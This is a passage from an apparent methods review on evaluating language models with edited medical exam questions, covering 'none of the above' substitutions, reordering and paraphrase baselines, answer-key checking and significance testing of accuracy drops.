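| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 11 | 9.3 | 30.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 6 | 7.7 | 25.0 |

On the 100 MedQA questions, accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points, far less than for most models in the 2025 MedQA study. These models are newer, reasoned at length and had the warning, so the smaller drop can't be credited to any one of these differences. The study treats "none" as correct on every edited question and doesn't describe a clinical review of that assumption, so some of the options marked wrong may be defensible second choices. That could partly explain the high rates on MedMCQA, though the models also got fewer of those questions right to begin with.

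GPT-5.5 chose "none" on 88% of the 100 questions and GPT-6 Sol on 74% of its 115. This doesn't show that the newer model is worse, because the questions were different and only GPT-5.5 had a warning.

GPT-5.5's sensitivity also cannot be calculated, because "none" was right on every question that offered it. If its false-NOTA rate were 2%, its *d*′ would be 3.2. If the rate were 20%, its *d*′ would be 2.0, well below GPT-6 Sol's. The ranking in the table has the same limitation. Gemini 3.5 Flash may be the best of the four at noticing a missing answer, or it may just be the most willing to choose "none".

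### Instructions matter more than penalties

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, compared several instructions on the same 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They deleted the correct option from each question and let the model either choose one of the other nine or write "ABSTAIN". They told the model it would get 4 points for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer.

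For their main measure, they kept only the questions a model had answered correctly in all three runs of the original version. This step would improve any NOTA test because it removes most cases where the model never knew the answer.

One instruction mentioned only the scoring. Another told the model to abstain if it was unsure, and a third to abstain if none of the choices was correct. With a penalty of 1 point, the models chose a wrong option on these shares of the questions they had reliably solved:

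| Model | Scoring only (%) | "If you are unsure" (%) | "If none … is correct" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 23.5 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 31.2 | 32.5 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 41.1 | 48.2 | 27.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 75.7 | 65.0 | 45.5 |

Gemini 3.0 Flash's failures fell by more than two-thirds when the instruction mentioned that every choice might be wrong. Telling it to abstain when unsure didn't help at all, perhaps because it wasn't uncertain about these problems, which it had solved three times out of three.

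Even with the clearest instruction, every model chose some wrong options. GPT-5 did so on 10.2% of the questions it had reliably solved, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 19.4%. These are mathematics problems, where a model can check its result against the listed options, so the errors seem more likely to come from reluctance to choose "none" or a slip in the second attempt than from not knowing the answer.

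Changing the penalty made almost no difference. As it rose from half a point to 2 points, no model's rate moved by more than 1.5 points. This looks like indifference to the cost of errors, but the scoring was generous to guessers. If *p* is the model's confidence in its best option and *k* the penalty, answering pays off on average when 4*p* is greater than *k*(1 − *p*), which means when

*p* > *k* / (4 + *k*)

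The break-even confidence is 11% for a penalty of half a point, 20% for 1 point and 33% for 2 points. A model with 90% confidence in a wrong option should answer at all three penalties, and one with 0% confidence in every option should abstain at all three. The size of the penalty should affect the choice only when the model's confidence is between 11% and 33%. Under the scoring-only instruction, which doesn't say that the answer may be missing, guessing could even be sensible.

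Kim and Jung didn't offer "ABSTAIN" on the original questions, so their results don't show whether the clearer instruction also made models abstain when the correct answer was listed. A tester could give both versions of every question under each instruction and plot recall against the false-NOTA rate. If the instruction only makes the model more willing to abstain, both rates should rise and *d*′ should stay about the same. If it makes the model check the options more carefully, recall should rise with little change in the false-NOTA rate.

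### How the share of "none" questions moves the score

Ranario, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) drew that kind of plot for a different change in *Open-weight vision-language models remain unreliable for agricultural image understanding across 372 datasets*. They asked eight models to identify plant species, diseases and other conditions in photographs. In 30% of the questions, the true answer was missing from the options, so "none" was correct. The wrong options were either plausible, such as other diseases of the same crop, or implausible, such as diseases of other crops.

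With implausible options, most models chose "none" more often both when it was right and when it was wrong, and the two rates rose by roughly the same amount. The implausible options made these models more likely to reject the whole list, but no better at detecting when the right answer was missing. Looking only at the correct "none" answers would therefore overstate their improvement, and a medical test with carelessly written wrong options could overstate a model's ability in the same way.

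Ranario and colleagues also changed the share of questions on which "none" was correct, from 30% to 10% and to 50%. If *r* is that share, overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = *r* × (missing-answer recall) + (1 − *r*) × (accuracy when the answer is listed)

With implausible options, Ministral-3-14B had a recall of 66.5% and got 29.8% of the other questions right. Its accuracy fell by 7.2 points when "none" was correct on 10% of the questions and rose by 7.7 points when it was correct on 50%. The formula predicts almost exactly these changes, assuming the model answers every question as before. No model's recall changed significantly with the share of questions on which "none" was correct. This makes sense because the models are given one question at a time, with no information about how often "none" is correct in the rest of the test.

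The rankings changed with the share of questions on which "none" was correct. Another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, would rank first if that share were half and fourth if it were a tenth. Ranario and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the two scores separately, along with the false-NOTA rate. In a set made up only of NOTA substitutions, *r* is 1, so the score equals missing-answer recall.

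## Reordering and rewording the case without changing its content

Reordering and rewording preserve the content of the case, so the model's answer should stay the same. Both edits are easy to make, because a script can shuffle sentences and a language model can rephrase them. The tester still has to check that the content is unchanged, which is easy to get wrong in a clinical case because the sequence of events and the way a patient describes a symptom can both be evidence.

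### Which facts can change places

Suppose a short vignette asks for the most likely cause of a woman's rash, and the answer is a reaction to an antibiotic.

| Version | Text | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Original | She started an antibiotic on Monday. An itchy rash appeared on Wednesday. Her temperature is normal and her lungs are clear. | The antibiotic is the likely cause |
| Examination findings swapped | … Her lungs are clear and her temperature is normal. | Same answer |
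| Events swapped | An itchy rash appeared on Monday. She started an antibiotic on Wednesday. … | The antibiotic can't have caused the rash |
| Sentences swapped, dates kept | An itchy rash appeared on Wednesday. She had started an antibiotic on Monday. … | Same answer |

Two findings from the same examination can usually be swapped because neither depends on the other. Sentences about events in a history can also be reordered if each event keeps its date. Without dates, readers tend to assume that events happened in the order they are described, so a script meant only to reorder an undated history may change the correct answer. The timing of test results must also be preserved, because a low blood sugar before a dose of insulin has a different meaning from one after it.

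A clinician can check a reordered case by reading it without the original, writing down the sequence of events and answering the question. If the sequence or the answer differs from the original's, the edit has changed the content. Words such as "then", "since" and "repeat" need extra checking because their meaning depends on what comes before them. The opening sentence does too, because it normally gives the reason for the visit.

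### Cases the model reads in full

Researchers first studied the effect of input order outside medicine. *Order Matters!* (2024) cites earlier work in which shuffling the premises of a logic problem cut performance by more than 30%. That result may not apply to a list of examination findings, which don't build on one another as the steps of a logic problem do. *The Order Effect* (2025) found only small changes when it shuffled GPT-4o's input on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions.

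There is little clinical evidence. The clearest test is in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024), which used the hospital records of 2,400 patients with one of four abdominal diseases. It kept the history first and presented the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging in all six possible orders. The largest difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst order was 18.0 percentage points, for Llama 2 Chat on pancreatitis. For the other two models, Open Assistant and WizardLM, the largest differences were 7.9 and 5.4 points, both on cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder).

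These figures are extremes because each compares the best of six orders with the worst, for the disease with the widest gap. Swapping two sections would typically change accuracy less. But accuracy can hold steady while some diagnoses change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the flip rate could be higher than the gaps suggest. The best order also differed from disease to disease, so a simple remedy such as always putting the imaging first would not work.

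The models were weak by current standards. When Hager and colleagues gave Llama 2 Chat laboratory results with their normal ranges, it recognised only 26.5% of the low results as low. Four hospital physicians diagnosed 80 of the same patients, but the researchers varied the order only for the models. There seems to be no comparable published test of the models in use in late 2026.

### Cases that arrive in pieces

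In newer studies, the model receives the case step by step and often decides when to answer. The order then affects both how the model weighs the facts and which facts it has seen when it answers. If it stops early, it answers without the remaining findings, as if they had been deleted from the case.

In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) built 1,050 cases of about 26 observations each from published case reports. After every observation, the model being tested either waited or chose one of ten diagnoses. Three other models had marked the point at which the evidence became sufficient, and the researchers reordered only the observations before that point. Across nine tested models, the final outcome changed in 29.0–52.9% of comparisons.

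The very large apparent order effect is a difference in "outcome", which includes whether the model answered at all. Many of the models also answered before the marked point, when the two versions had not yet shown them the same facts; Qwen3-8B did so in 99.1% of cases. Among pairs in which a model had not yet answered at that point in either order, the probabilities it gave the ten diagnoses were very similar, although the outcomes still often differed. Order seems to have affected the model's decision to stop more than its assessment of the diagnoses.

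Some of the change may not be due to order. Feng and colleagues also added either a repeated finding or irrelevant text to each case. Neither addition contained new information about the disease, yet the model's next response differed between the two versions in 5.5–34.4% of comparisons. The observations were originally in chronological order, so moving them may also have changed the patient's history in some cases.

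*Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) moved only the laboratory results, placing them at the second, fifth or last of ten steps. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer as soon as it saw them in 75.0% of cases when they came second, 13.9% when they came fifth and 8.3% when they came last. The researchers conclude that laboratory results lead models to answer too soon, but the fall from 75.0% exaggerates the effect of moving the results, because the later they come, the more often the model has already answered. In cases with nine steps, GPT-5-mini's first answer came at step 3.7 on average.

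The sample may also be small. The paper describes 249 cases with laboratory findings, but no whole number of cases out of 249 rounds to 75.0%. All three percentages fit counts of 27, 5 and 3 out of 36 cases, and the separate figures for diseases that do and don't depend on laboratory tests fit groups of 25 and 11.

The same study includes a more informative comparison. On MedQA, GPT-5-mini scored 95.5% when it saw the whole case at once and 95.0% when the case came in pieces with the question at the end, so splitting up the facts did little harm by itself. When the question came first, the model could answer before seeing all the pieces, and only 76.5% of its first answers were correct.

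Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, avoided the stopping problem by asking for an answer at five fixed points. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated how urgent the patient's case was in 425 simulated conversations with a nurse. In one version, the researchers moved the first four turns, which contain the patient's main complaint, to the end. This changed the models' agreement with the correct ratings at first, but every model's agreement returned to its original level once the model had read the whole conversation.

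The title describes the models as anchored on the main complaint. They do seem to depend on it heavily, but its position at the start doesn't seem to be the reason, because moving it had no lasting effect. Shuffling pairs of turns throughout the conversation, however, changed agreement at every point, including the last. This may be a true order effect, or the follow-up questions may have made less sense when separated from the turns they followed up on.

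Three clinicians also rated 50 of the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they scored at least 0.887, while the best model scored 0.295. The clinicians were much better at triage, but they read the conversations only in the original order, so the comparison doesn't measure whether they were less sensitive to order.

When the model asks the questions, the opening can also affect what it asks next. Kesmen, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *CLIMB*, created patients with two equally severe diseases and ran each consultation twice, opening with the findings of one disease or the other. GPT-5.6 identified the disease that opened the consultation about twice as often as the other. Its questions tended to stay on that disease, so the two consultations probably uncovered different facts. In a separate experiment, when the opening included symptoms common to both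 diseases, GPT-5.6 found the second disease in 51% of cases instead of 37%. These results matter for chatbot design, but the experiments don't test the effect of presenting the same evidence in a different order.

### Physicians respond to order too

Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1998), in *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information*, gave 315 family physicians the same facts about a young woman with painful urination. Her history and examination suggested a urinary tract infection, but her laboratory results made one less likely. Physicians who read the laboratory results last put the probability of infection at 50.9% on average, compared with 59.1% for those who read the history and examination last.

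Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996), in *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, found a similar preference for information presented last. The patient in their case had a new neurological disturbance and a history of lung cancer, which can spread to the brain. Physicians thought a transient ischemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain) less likely when the cancer history came at the end of the case than at the beginning. The effect did not vary with the physicians' experience.

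The order of information doesn't always affect the final diagnosis. In *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents' Diagnostic Accuracy*, Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues (2022) gave 52 cardiology residents twelve chest pain cases, with either the history or the heart tracing first. The two groups scored nearly the same, 0.75 and 0.74 out of 1.

So an order effect doesn't prove that a model ignores the findings, since these physicians were clearly using them. It is hard to compare the size of the effect in physicians and models, because an 8-point shift in probability often leaves the leading diagnosis unchanged, and most of the model studies record only the final choice. Asking models and physicians for probabilities on the same reordered cases would show whether order affects models more.

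### Shuffling the answer options

Reordering the options is a separate test. In the heparin question, moving "1,500 units" from B to D would detect a model that had memorised the letter or tends to choose B. It wouldn't detect a model that picks 1,500 because the number is familiar, so passing doesn't show whether the model used the man's weight.

Published results vary widely. *SurgiQ* (2026) shuffled the options of surgical questions for 35 models and found mostly small changes in accuracy, within about half a point for Qwen2.5-72B. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) reports a flip rate of 59.1% on 4,183 questions from MedMCQA. Part of the difference may come from the different measures, because accuracy records only the net change in correct answers.

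*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) reports the largest drop. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on 200 MedQA questions fell from 76.5% to 32.0% when the answer options were shuffled, and it chose the same option text as before on only 28.5% of them. The paper attributes this to sensitivity to position, but a model that generally preferred one letter could hardly have scored 76.5% on the original order. To fall this far, it would need to have memorised the correct letter for most of the questions. A mistake in matching the model's letters to the shuffled options would produce similar numbers, so I would want to see the raw answers before relying on this result.

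*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) has a better design. For each of 60 triage prompts with four options, it tests all 23 other ways of assigning the letters A to D, then counts how often the model chooses the same letter as it did originally and how often it chooses the same option, whatever its letter. A model that follows the content should choose the same option every time, but the same letter in only 5 of the 23 versions (22%). For a model that follows the letter, the two figures are reversed.

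### Changing the style or format

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 36 medical students on the same rewritten cases. The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med. The models and students answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient: whether the patient should manage the problem at home, whether the patient should come in for a visit, and whether to order a test, referral or other resource.

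For the style edits, a small Llama model rewrote 100 patient messages and summaries to sound either unsure, with words such as "maybe" and "sort of", or more expressive, with words such as "wow" and "really". For the format edits, two copies of GPT-4 played doctor and patient in a consultation based on each of 100 vignettes, and GPT-4 then summarised the patient's replies. Three students read each version of a case, and no student saw more than one version of the same case.

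The researchers report that style affected the models more than the students. They measured stability with mutual information, which captures how well the answer to the original case predicts the answer to the rewritten one. The score also depends on how much the answers vary between cases. A model that says yes to every case scores zero even though it never changes an answer, while a reader who is just as consistent but says yes to half the cases gets the highest possible score. The models' answers were nearly uniform on two of the three questions, because they almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended a resource. Their low scores may therefore partly reflect how little their answers varied between patients.

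Changing the format, by contrast, affected the students' answers more than the models'. With the summaries, the students recommended managing at home over 30% more often and ordered about 20% fewer resources, while the models' recommendations stayed much the same overall. The simulated patient answered only what the simulated doctor asked, so any finding the doctor didn't ask about was missing from the conversation and the summary. Students who ordered fewer tests when a worrying finding was missing were responding correctly to the text they were given, so the models' steadier recommendations don't necessarily mean they are more robust. Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that the new formats may have left out relevant information. They also suggest that models may be better than people at interpreting text written by models.

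### Keeping only the cases where physicians agreed

In the follow-up study, *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to deal with edits that change the content by accident. They replaced the students with ten physicians who had 12 years' experience on average. GPT-4o rewrote the cases, again making the patient sound unsure or more expressive, or changing or removing the patient's gender. Five models answered the same three questions as before. The correct answer was the majority view of three physicians who had read the original version.

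On the original cases, GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians scored 90.5%. The physicians' score was somewhat inflated because each physician's vote counted towards the majority that defined the correct answer. On the expressive rewrites, GPT-4o lost 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 15.9. MedGemma 27B had the lowest score on the original cases but never lost more than 3.6 points.

A rewrite that makes a patient sound unsure about chest pain might reasonably change a physician's advice, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over all four kinds of rewrite, the physicians gained 0.8 points on these cases, while DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2, Qwen2.5-32B 13.0, GPT-4o 3.6, Llama 3.3 70B 3.5 and MedGemma 27B 1.3.

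The restriction makes it less likely that altered content explains the models' losses, but it isn't evidence that physicians are steadier than the models. The physicians' change is close to zero largely because the researchers removed the cases where the majority of physicians had changed their answer. If the researchers had kept only the cases where GPT-4o's answer stayed the same, GPT-4o would have looked steady and the physicians would not have. A fairer comparison would use one group of physicians to select the cases and a second group to measure how much physicians change.

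Gourabathina and colleagues point out that two versions of a case can get the same verdict without being equivalent. Patients with severe and mild chest pain may both need a visit, so a rewrite could make the pain milder without changing the yes-or-no answer.

### When the answer stays the same

A model that ignores the findings also passes, as it would with any edit that preserves the case's content. If a model recommends a test or other resource for every patient, as the MedPerturb models nearly did, it will pass on that question however the tester rewrites the case.

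Adding an edit that changes the correct answer exposes a model that ignores the decisive finding. A tester could write the heparin question in two orders, with the man's weight near the beginning or near the end, and give each order with a weight of 50 kg and of 100 kg. The correct answer is 1,500 units at 50 kg and 3,000 units at 100 kg, regardless of order. A model that always answers 1,500 would show no order effect, but it would get both 100 kg versions wrong. If a model answered 3,000 for the 100 kg man only when his weight came near the end, and the same pattern held over repeated runs and many similar questions, the order of the facts would be affecting whether the model used the decisive finding.

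## Checking the edited questions and sizing the drop

A model that reasons perfectly gives the true answer to every edited question, so it is marked wrong whenever the answer key is wrong. If *e* is the share of edited questions with a wrong key, the model scores 1 − *e*, and its accuracy drops by *e* because of the wrong keys alone.

In the MedQA study by Bedi and colleagues, a clinician rejected 32 of 100 NOTA substitutions. If "none" was the wrong answer to all 32, a perfect reasoner would have scored only about 68% without the review. That 32-point drop is larger than three of the six models' drops on the questions that passed. The rejection rate is only a rough guide to other question sets, because with a sample of 100 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 42%, and another clinician might have been more lenient.

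Wrong approvals can also lower a model's score. If the clinician mistakenly approved six of the 68 questions, a perfect reasoner would lose 8.8 points, the same amount DeepSeek-R1 lost.

Only errors that the edit introduces add to a perfect reasoner's drop in score, because if the original key was already wrong, the reasoner loses the mark in both versions. But Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found that such errors, when widespread in a benchmark, can hide real model failures, presumably because people easily blame a model's last few mistakes on the key. They propose "platinum" benchmarks, which people have carefully checked to remove wrong labels and ambiguous questions.

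Wrong keys can also distort a ranking. If another option is still correct but the key lists "none", a model that chooses "none" out of habit gets the mark over a careful model that chooses the correct option.

### Who should check the key

Clinicians are the best judges of whether an edited question has one right answer, but their time is expensive. Bedi and colleagues used only one, so we don't know how often a second would have disagreed. That clinician was also asked to confirm that "none" was correct, and someone who already knows the intended answer may accept it too readily. In a stricter check, two clinicians would see the edited question without the answer key, and each would answer it and name any other option they would defend. Researchers would then drop the question if either clinician disagreed with the key.

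When a set is too large for clinicians to check every question, they can check a random sample. If they find no errors in *n* questions, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. After finding none in 100 questions, for example, the true rate could still be about 3%.

Language models are cheaper judges. *Artificial Authority* (2026), a review of their use in healthcare, describes a GPT-4o judge that rated answers to medical questions on qualities such as accuracy and completeness. On a scale from 0 to 3, its average error fell from 1.20 with the first prompt to 0.94 after the researchers added examples, and to 0.62 after they added scoring guidelines. It also caught some mistakes that human reviewers had missed, such as including drugs that don't treat asthma. Still, 0.62 is about a fifth of the scale, and the judge had a reference answer to work from. Deciding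 whether an edited question still has exactly one right answer is probably harder.

A model judge may also share a misconception with the model under test. Both then favour the same wrong answer key, and the tested model earns a mark for its mistake. This is a particular concern when testers keep producing new questions, as they can with the benchmark that Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) built using six leading models in a round-robin in *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. A clinician's approval of one batch of such questions doesn't cover the next, so each batch needs its own sample check.

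Automatic filters take the least effort of the safeguards and catch the fewest problems. A script can remove questions with "all of the above" among the options, or flag a case that gives the patient's weight in two units. It can also flag phrases such as "most appropriate next step", but it can't determine whether the second-best option is defensible. A sensible order is to run the filters first, then use model judges to flag doubtful questions, and leave the decision to clinicians. Model judges shouldn't approve questions alone, because a flawed question that they all miss would never reach a clinician.

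### How much is a loss of six questions?

Even with a correct answer key, a drop in score could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 answered 63 of the 68 questions correctly before the substitution and 57 after it, a net loss of six. Because both scores come from the same questions, they should be compared question by question. Only *discordant pairs*, questions that the model answered correctly in one version and incorrectly in the other, give information about the direction of the change.

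McNemar's test uses only the discordant pairs. Let *b* be the number of losses (right before, wrong after) and *c* the number of gains (wrong before, right after). If the edit made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to be a loss or a gain, like a coin toss. With *n* = *b* + *c* and more losses than gains, the exact two-sided *p*-value is

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *c*)] / 2ⁿ

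where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. This is the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the observed one if only chance were at work. By convention, researchers call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05.

With six losses and no gains, *p* = 2 × 1/64 = 0.031. But other splits also give a net loss of six:

| Losses | Gains | Net loss | Exact *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
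| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 6 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.109 |
| 11 | 5 | 6 | 0.210 |

The last row is the extreme case for DeepSeek-R1, because the model got only five of the original questions wrong and so could gain at most five. Bedi and colleagues report a statistically significant decline even for the two most resilient models. For DeepSeek-R1, the decline is significant under the exact test only if the model had no gains. Under a common approximation to the test, it would also be significant with seven losses and one gain (*p* = 0.034). The researchers don't report which version they used or how many pairs were discordant, and they may have run the test on the 74 questions that the published confidence intervals suggest.

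The other five results don't depend on the missing counts. OpenAI's o3-mini had a net loss of 11 and could have gained at most three questions, so the least favourable split is 14 losses and three gains, which gives *p* = 0.013. For the remaining four models, the least favourable split gives a *p* below 0.003.

The discordant pairs also determine how precisely a study has measured the drop. With six losses and no gains, an approximate 95% interval for DeepSeek-R1's drop runs from 2 to 16 points. With 11 losses and five gains, the net loss is still six, but the interval runs from a gain of about 3 points to a drop of 20. A model with the second pattern may also be unstable in general, since 16 of its results changed.

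Papers should therefore publish each model's losses and gains, or better still its answer to every question. The losses and gains take one extra line in a table, and readers can't work them out from the two accuracies.

Anyone planning a test can use the same reasoning to decide how many questions to include. Suppose an edit turns 10% of a model's answers from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, a net drop of 5 points. The test then needs about 470 questions for an 80% chance of a significant result. If 12.5% of answers go from right to wrong and 2.5% from wrong to right, a net drop of 10 points, about 115 questions are enough.

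### Every edit also changes the wording

A significant drop shows that the edited questions got different results, but not which part of the edit was responsible. In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues argue that nobody can change one fact in a text without changing something else. Replacing "he" with "she" throughout a vignette changes the patient's gender, but also which words appear and how often. Writing "gender: female" at the top would make the same factual change with different words, and the model might respond differently. The result therefore reflects both the intended change and the wording used to make it.

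Their remedy is to add a second edit that changes the wording but not the meaning, which serves as a control, like a placebo. The tester checks whether the targeted edit changes the model's answers more than this rewording does. The amount of change that the rewording causes is the *paraphrase baseline*.

The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the edit does. Yang and colleagues measured this as the share of tokens changed, where tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. When GPT-5.2 paraphrased about 5% of the tokens in each case, Llama 3.1 8B changed its advice on managing the problem at home in 6% of cases. When GPT-5.2 paraphrased 60% of the tokens, the advice changed in 14% of cases. A one-word edit would therefore look harmless next to a thorough rewrite, even if the word mattered.

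GPT-5.2 had up to 50 attempts per case to write a paraphrase that matched the size of the edit. For example, one patient's message describes a "somewhat intense ache" in the arms after sneezing. Swapping the patient's gender changes one of the message's 58 tokens, so the matching paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat intense" with "fairly intense".

### Flips and smaller shifts

Yang and colleagues compared several measures of change. The flip rate is the simplest, but it misses any change in the model's confidence that leaves the top answer in place. *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) captures such changes by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each option. If *P*(*k*) is the probability of option *k* before the edit and *Q*(*k*) the probability after it, let *M*(*k*) be the average of the two. Then

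JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*k*) log₂[*P*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*k*) log₂[*Q*(*k*)/*M*(*k*)]

where each sum runs over all the options. The result is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

Suppose a model's probability for "yes" falls from 95% to 85%. The answer is still "yes", so the flip rate doesn't count the change, even though the JSD is about 0.02. If the probability falls from 52% to 48%, the answer flips and the change is counted, but the JSD is only about 0.001.

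For each case, the researchers subtracted the JSD caused by the paraphrase from the JSD caused by the targeted edit, then tested whether the average difference was above zero. In their simulations, this test detected moderate effects far more reliably than the flip rate did.

The gender swaps on 919 MedQA questions gave these results for two models derived from DeepSeek-R1:

| Model size | Flip rate, gender swap (%) | Flip rate, paraphrase (%) | *p* | JSD, gender swap | JSD, paraphrase | *p* |
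|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.9 | 14.1 | 0.27 | 0.101 | 0.096 | 0.29 |
| 70 billion parameters | 7.4 | 6.0 | 0.038 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.016 |

The nearly equal flip rates are for the smaller model. The larger model responded more to gender than to paraphrasing on both measures, although the excess was only about 13 flips in 919 questions. The baseline shows that most of the flips would have happened with any edit of that size, though some gender effect remains.

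### What is left of MedPerturb

Yang and colleagues then applied the baseline to MedPerturb, the dataset in which Gourabathina and colleagues had changed patients' gender and writing style. They tested two Llama 3.1 models with four kinds of edit, three questions about each patient and five measures of change, for a total of 120 tests. Only five were significant, all for the expressive rewrites on the 8B model. These rewrites changed its advice on managing at home more often than the paraphrases did, by 17 percentage points. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a significant effect on either model.

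The researchers divided the usual 5% significance threshold by 12 to allow for the number of tests. At this stricter threshold, chance alone would produce about 0.5 false alarms in 120 tests, compared with about six at 5%. Five tests met the stricter threshold, so the effect of expressive language on the smaller model is probably real.

The other 115 results are weaker evidence that there was no effect, because each test had only 100 cases and the strict threshold makes small effects hard to find. The reanalysis also had no human readers, so checking the original comparison with medical students would require giving them the paraphrases too.

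The paraphrases matched the size of the gender edits well, with 98% within half a percentage point of the target. They often failed to match the style edits, which rewrote more than half of a typical message, and every paraphrase that missed the target changed too little. Comparing a targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes less makes the edit's effect look larger, so the misses can't explain the null results, though they may slightly exaggerate the effect of expressive language.

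Two controls show that the method can distinguish a strong effect from no effect. For the positive control, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The 8B model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the 70B model's in 96%, far above the paraphrase baseline. For the negative control, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. Four of the five measures showed no excess over that baseline for the 8B model, and the fifth was borderline.

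The positive control is very easy to pass. A test on 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses better demonstrates that the method can detect a small effect, given thousands of cases. Changing the person in a biography to female made Qwen3-32B less inclined to choose "professor", even though the change added only 0.7 percentage points to the flip rate.

All the models in the medical tests are small or old by late 2026 standards. The 70B models were steadier than the 8B ones, so a current leading model may have a lower baseline, and testers need to measure it directly. JSD also requires the model's probabilities, which developers of closed models such as Claude don't provide.

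The paraphrases can also be flawed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that even slight rewording can change a clinical case, for instance by making the patient seem less reliable. Changing "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense" may make an ache sound a little worse. If paraphrases change the meaning, the baseline is too high and the test will miss real effects. Clinicians should check the paraphrases as carefully as the targeted edits.

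### Counting moves to the target

When an edit is meant to change the answer, the baseline must be scored differently. In the heparin question, raising the man's weight to 100 kg should change the answer from 1,500 to 3,000 units. A change to 6,000 is also a flip, but to the wrong answer. The test should therefore count how often the model switches to the stated target and compare that with how often it switches to the same option after a paraphrase.

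Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly in their original form. After the targeted edit, it moves to the new correct answer on 70, chooses another wrong option on 10 and keeps its old answer on 20. After a paraphrase of the same size, it changes 6 answers, 2 of them to the answer that the targeted edit makes correct. The effect of the finding is 70 − 2 = 68 points. Subtracting flip rates, which count every changed answer, would give 80 − 6 = 74 points and credit the model for wrong answers.

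General sensitivity to wording makes a model look worse when its answer should stay the same, and better when its answer should change and the tester counts any change as success. This sensitivity can't explain why a model keeps its old answer, so the 20 unchanged answers in the example are the clearest sign that the model didn't use the new finding or gave it too little weight.

A NOTA substitution changes the answer options but not the case, so a paraphrased vignette is a poor baseline for it. A version that replaces a wrong option with "none of the above" is a better baseline because it makes a similar change in the same place.

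### Asking the same question again

Randomness alone can change many answers. If a model answers B on 90% of runs and A on 10%, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (1 − 0.9² − 0.1²). Running each version of the question once would then show an 18% flip rate even if the edit had no effect.

Yang and colleagues measured this randomness by asking each MedPerturb question ten times in every version. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers more than repetition alone did. But 12 of those 14 effects were not significant against the paraphrase baseline. Repeated runs can't replace paraphrases because they don't show how the model responds to new wording. The two tests also used different statistics, and the researchers don't claim that the choice of baseline explains the whole difference.

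With several runs per version, a tester can compare each question's share of correct answers across versions. Rerunning one question doesn't add evidence about other questions, so ten runs of 68 questions are still a sample of 68. Repetition is also a poor way to rule out rare failures, because ten correct answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%. Kim, Gu and colleagues concentrate runs on questions where a model is prone to fail, which needed up to 156 times fewer runs than sampling all questions equally.

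Current models still vary on very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts about text and images, such as counting the coffee mugs that aren't steaming. The prompts form 136 families of four closely related questions. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers each of the four questions correctly on all four attempts, for 16 correct answers in all (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

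The five best models scored 96–98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on families. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% on families. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% on families, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. Each of the five best models could solve every family when one success in several tries was enough, so their failures came from inconsistency.

The score is bound to fall when all 16 answers in a family must be correct. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, a 97.8% chance of success on each answer would give a family score of only 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. It scored much higher, so its errors were concentrated in a few families. A tester who runs only one version of each question could easily miss these errors or exaggerate the problem.

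Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often models fail on ordinary questions. It is an even poorer guide to medical questions, because visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers and most vignettes contain only text. Human raters averaged 90.8% on one attempt, but there is no human score for whole families to compare with the models'.

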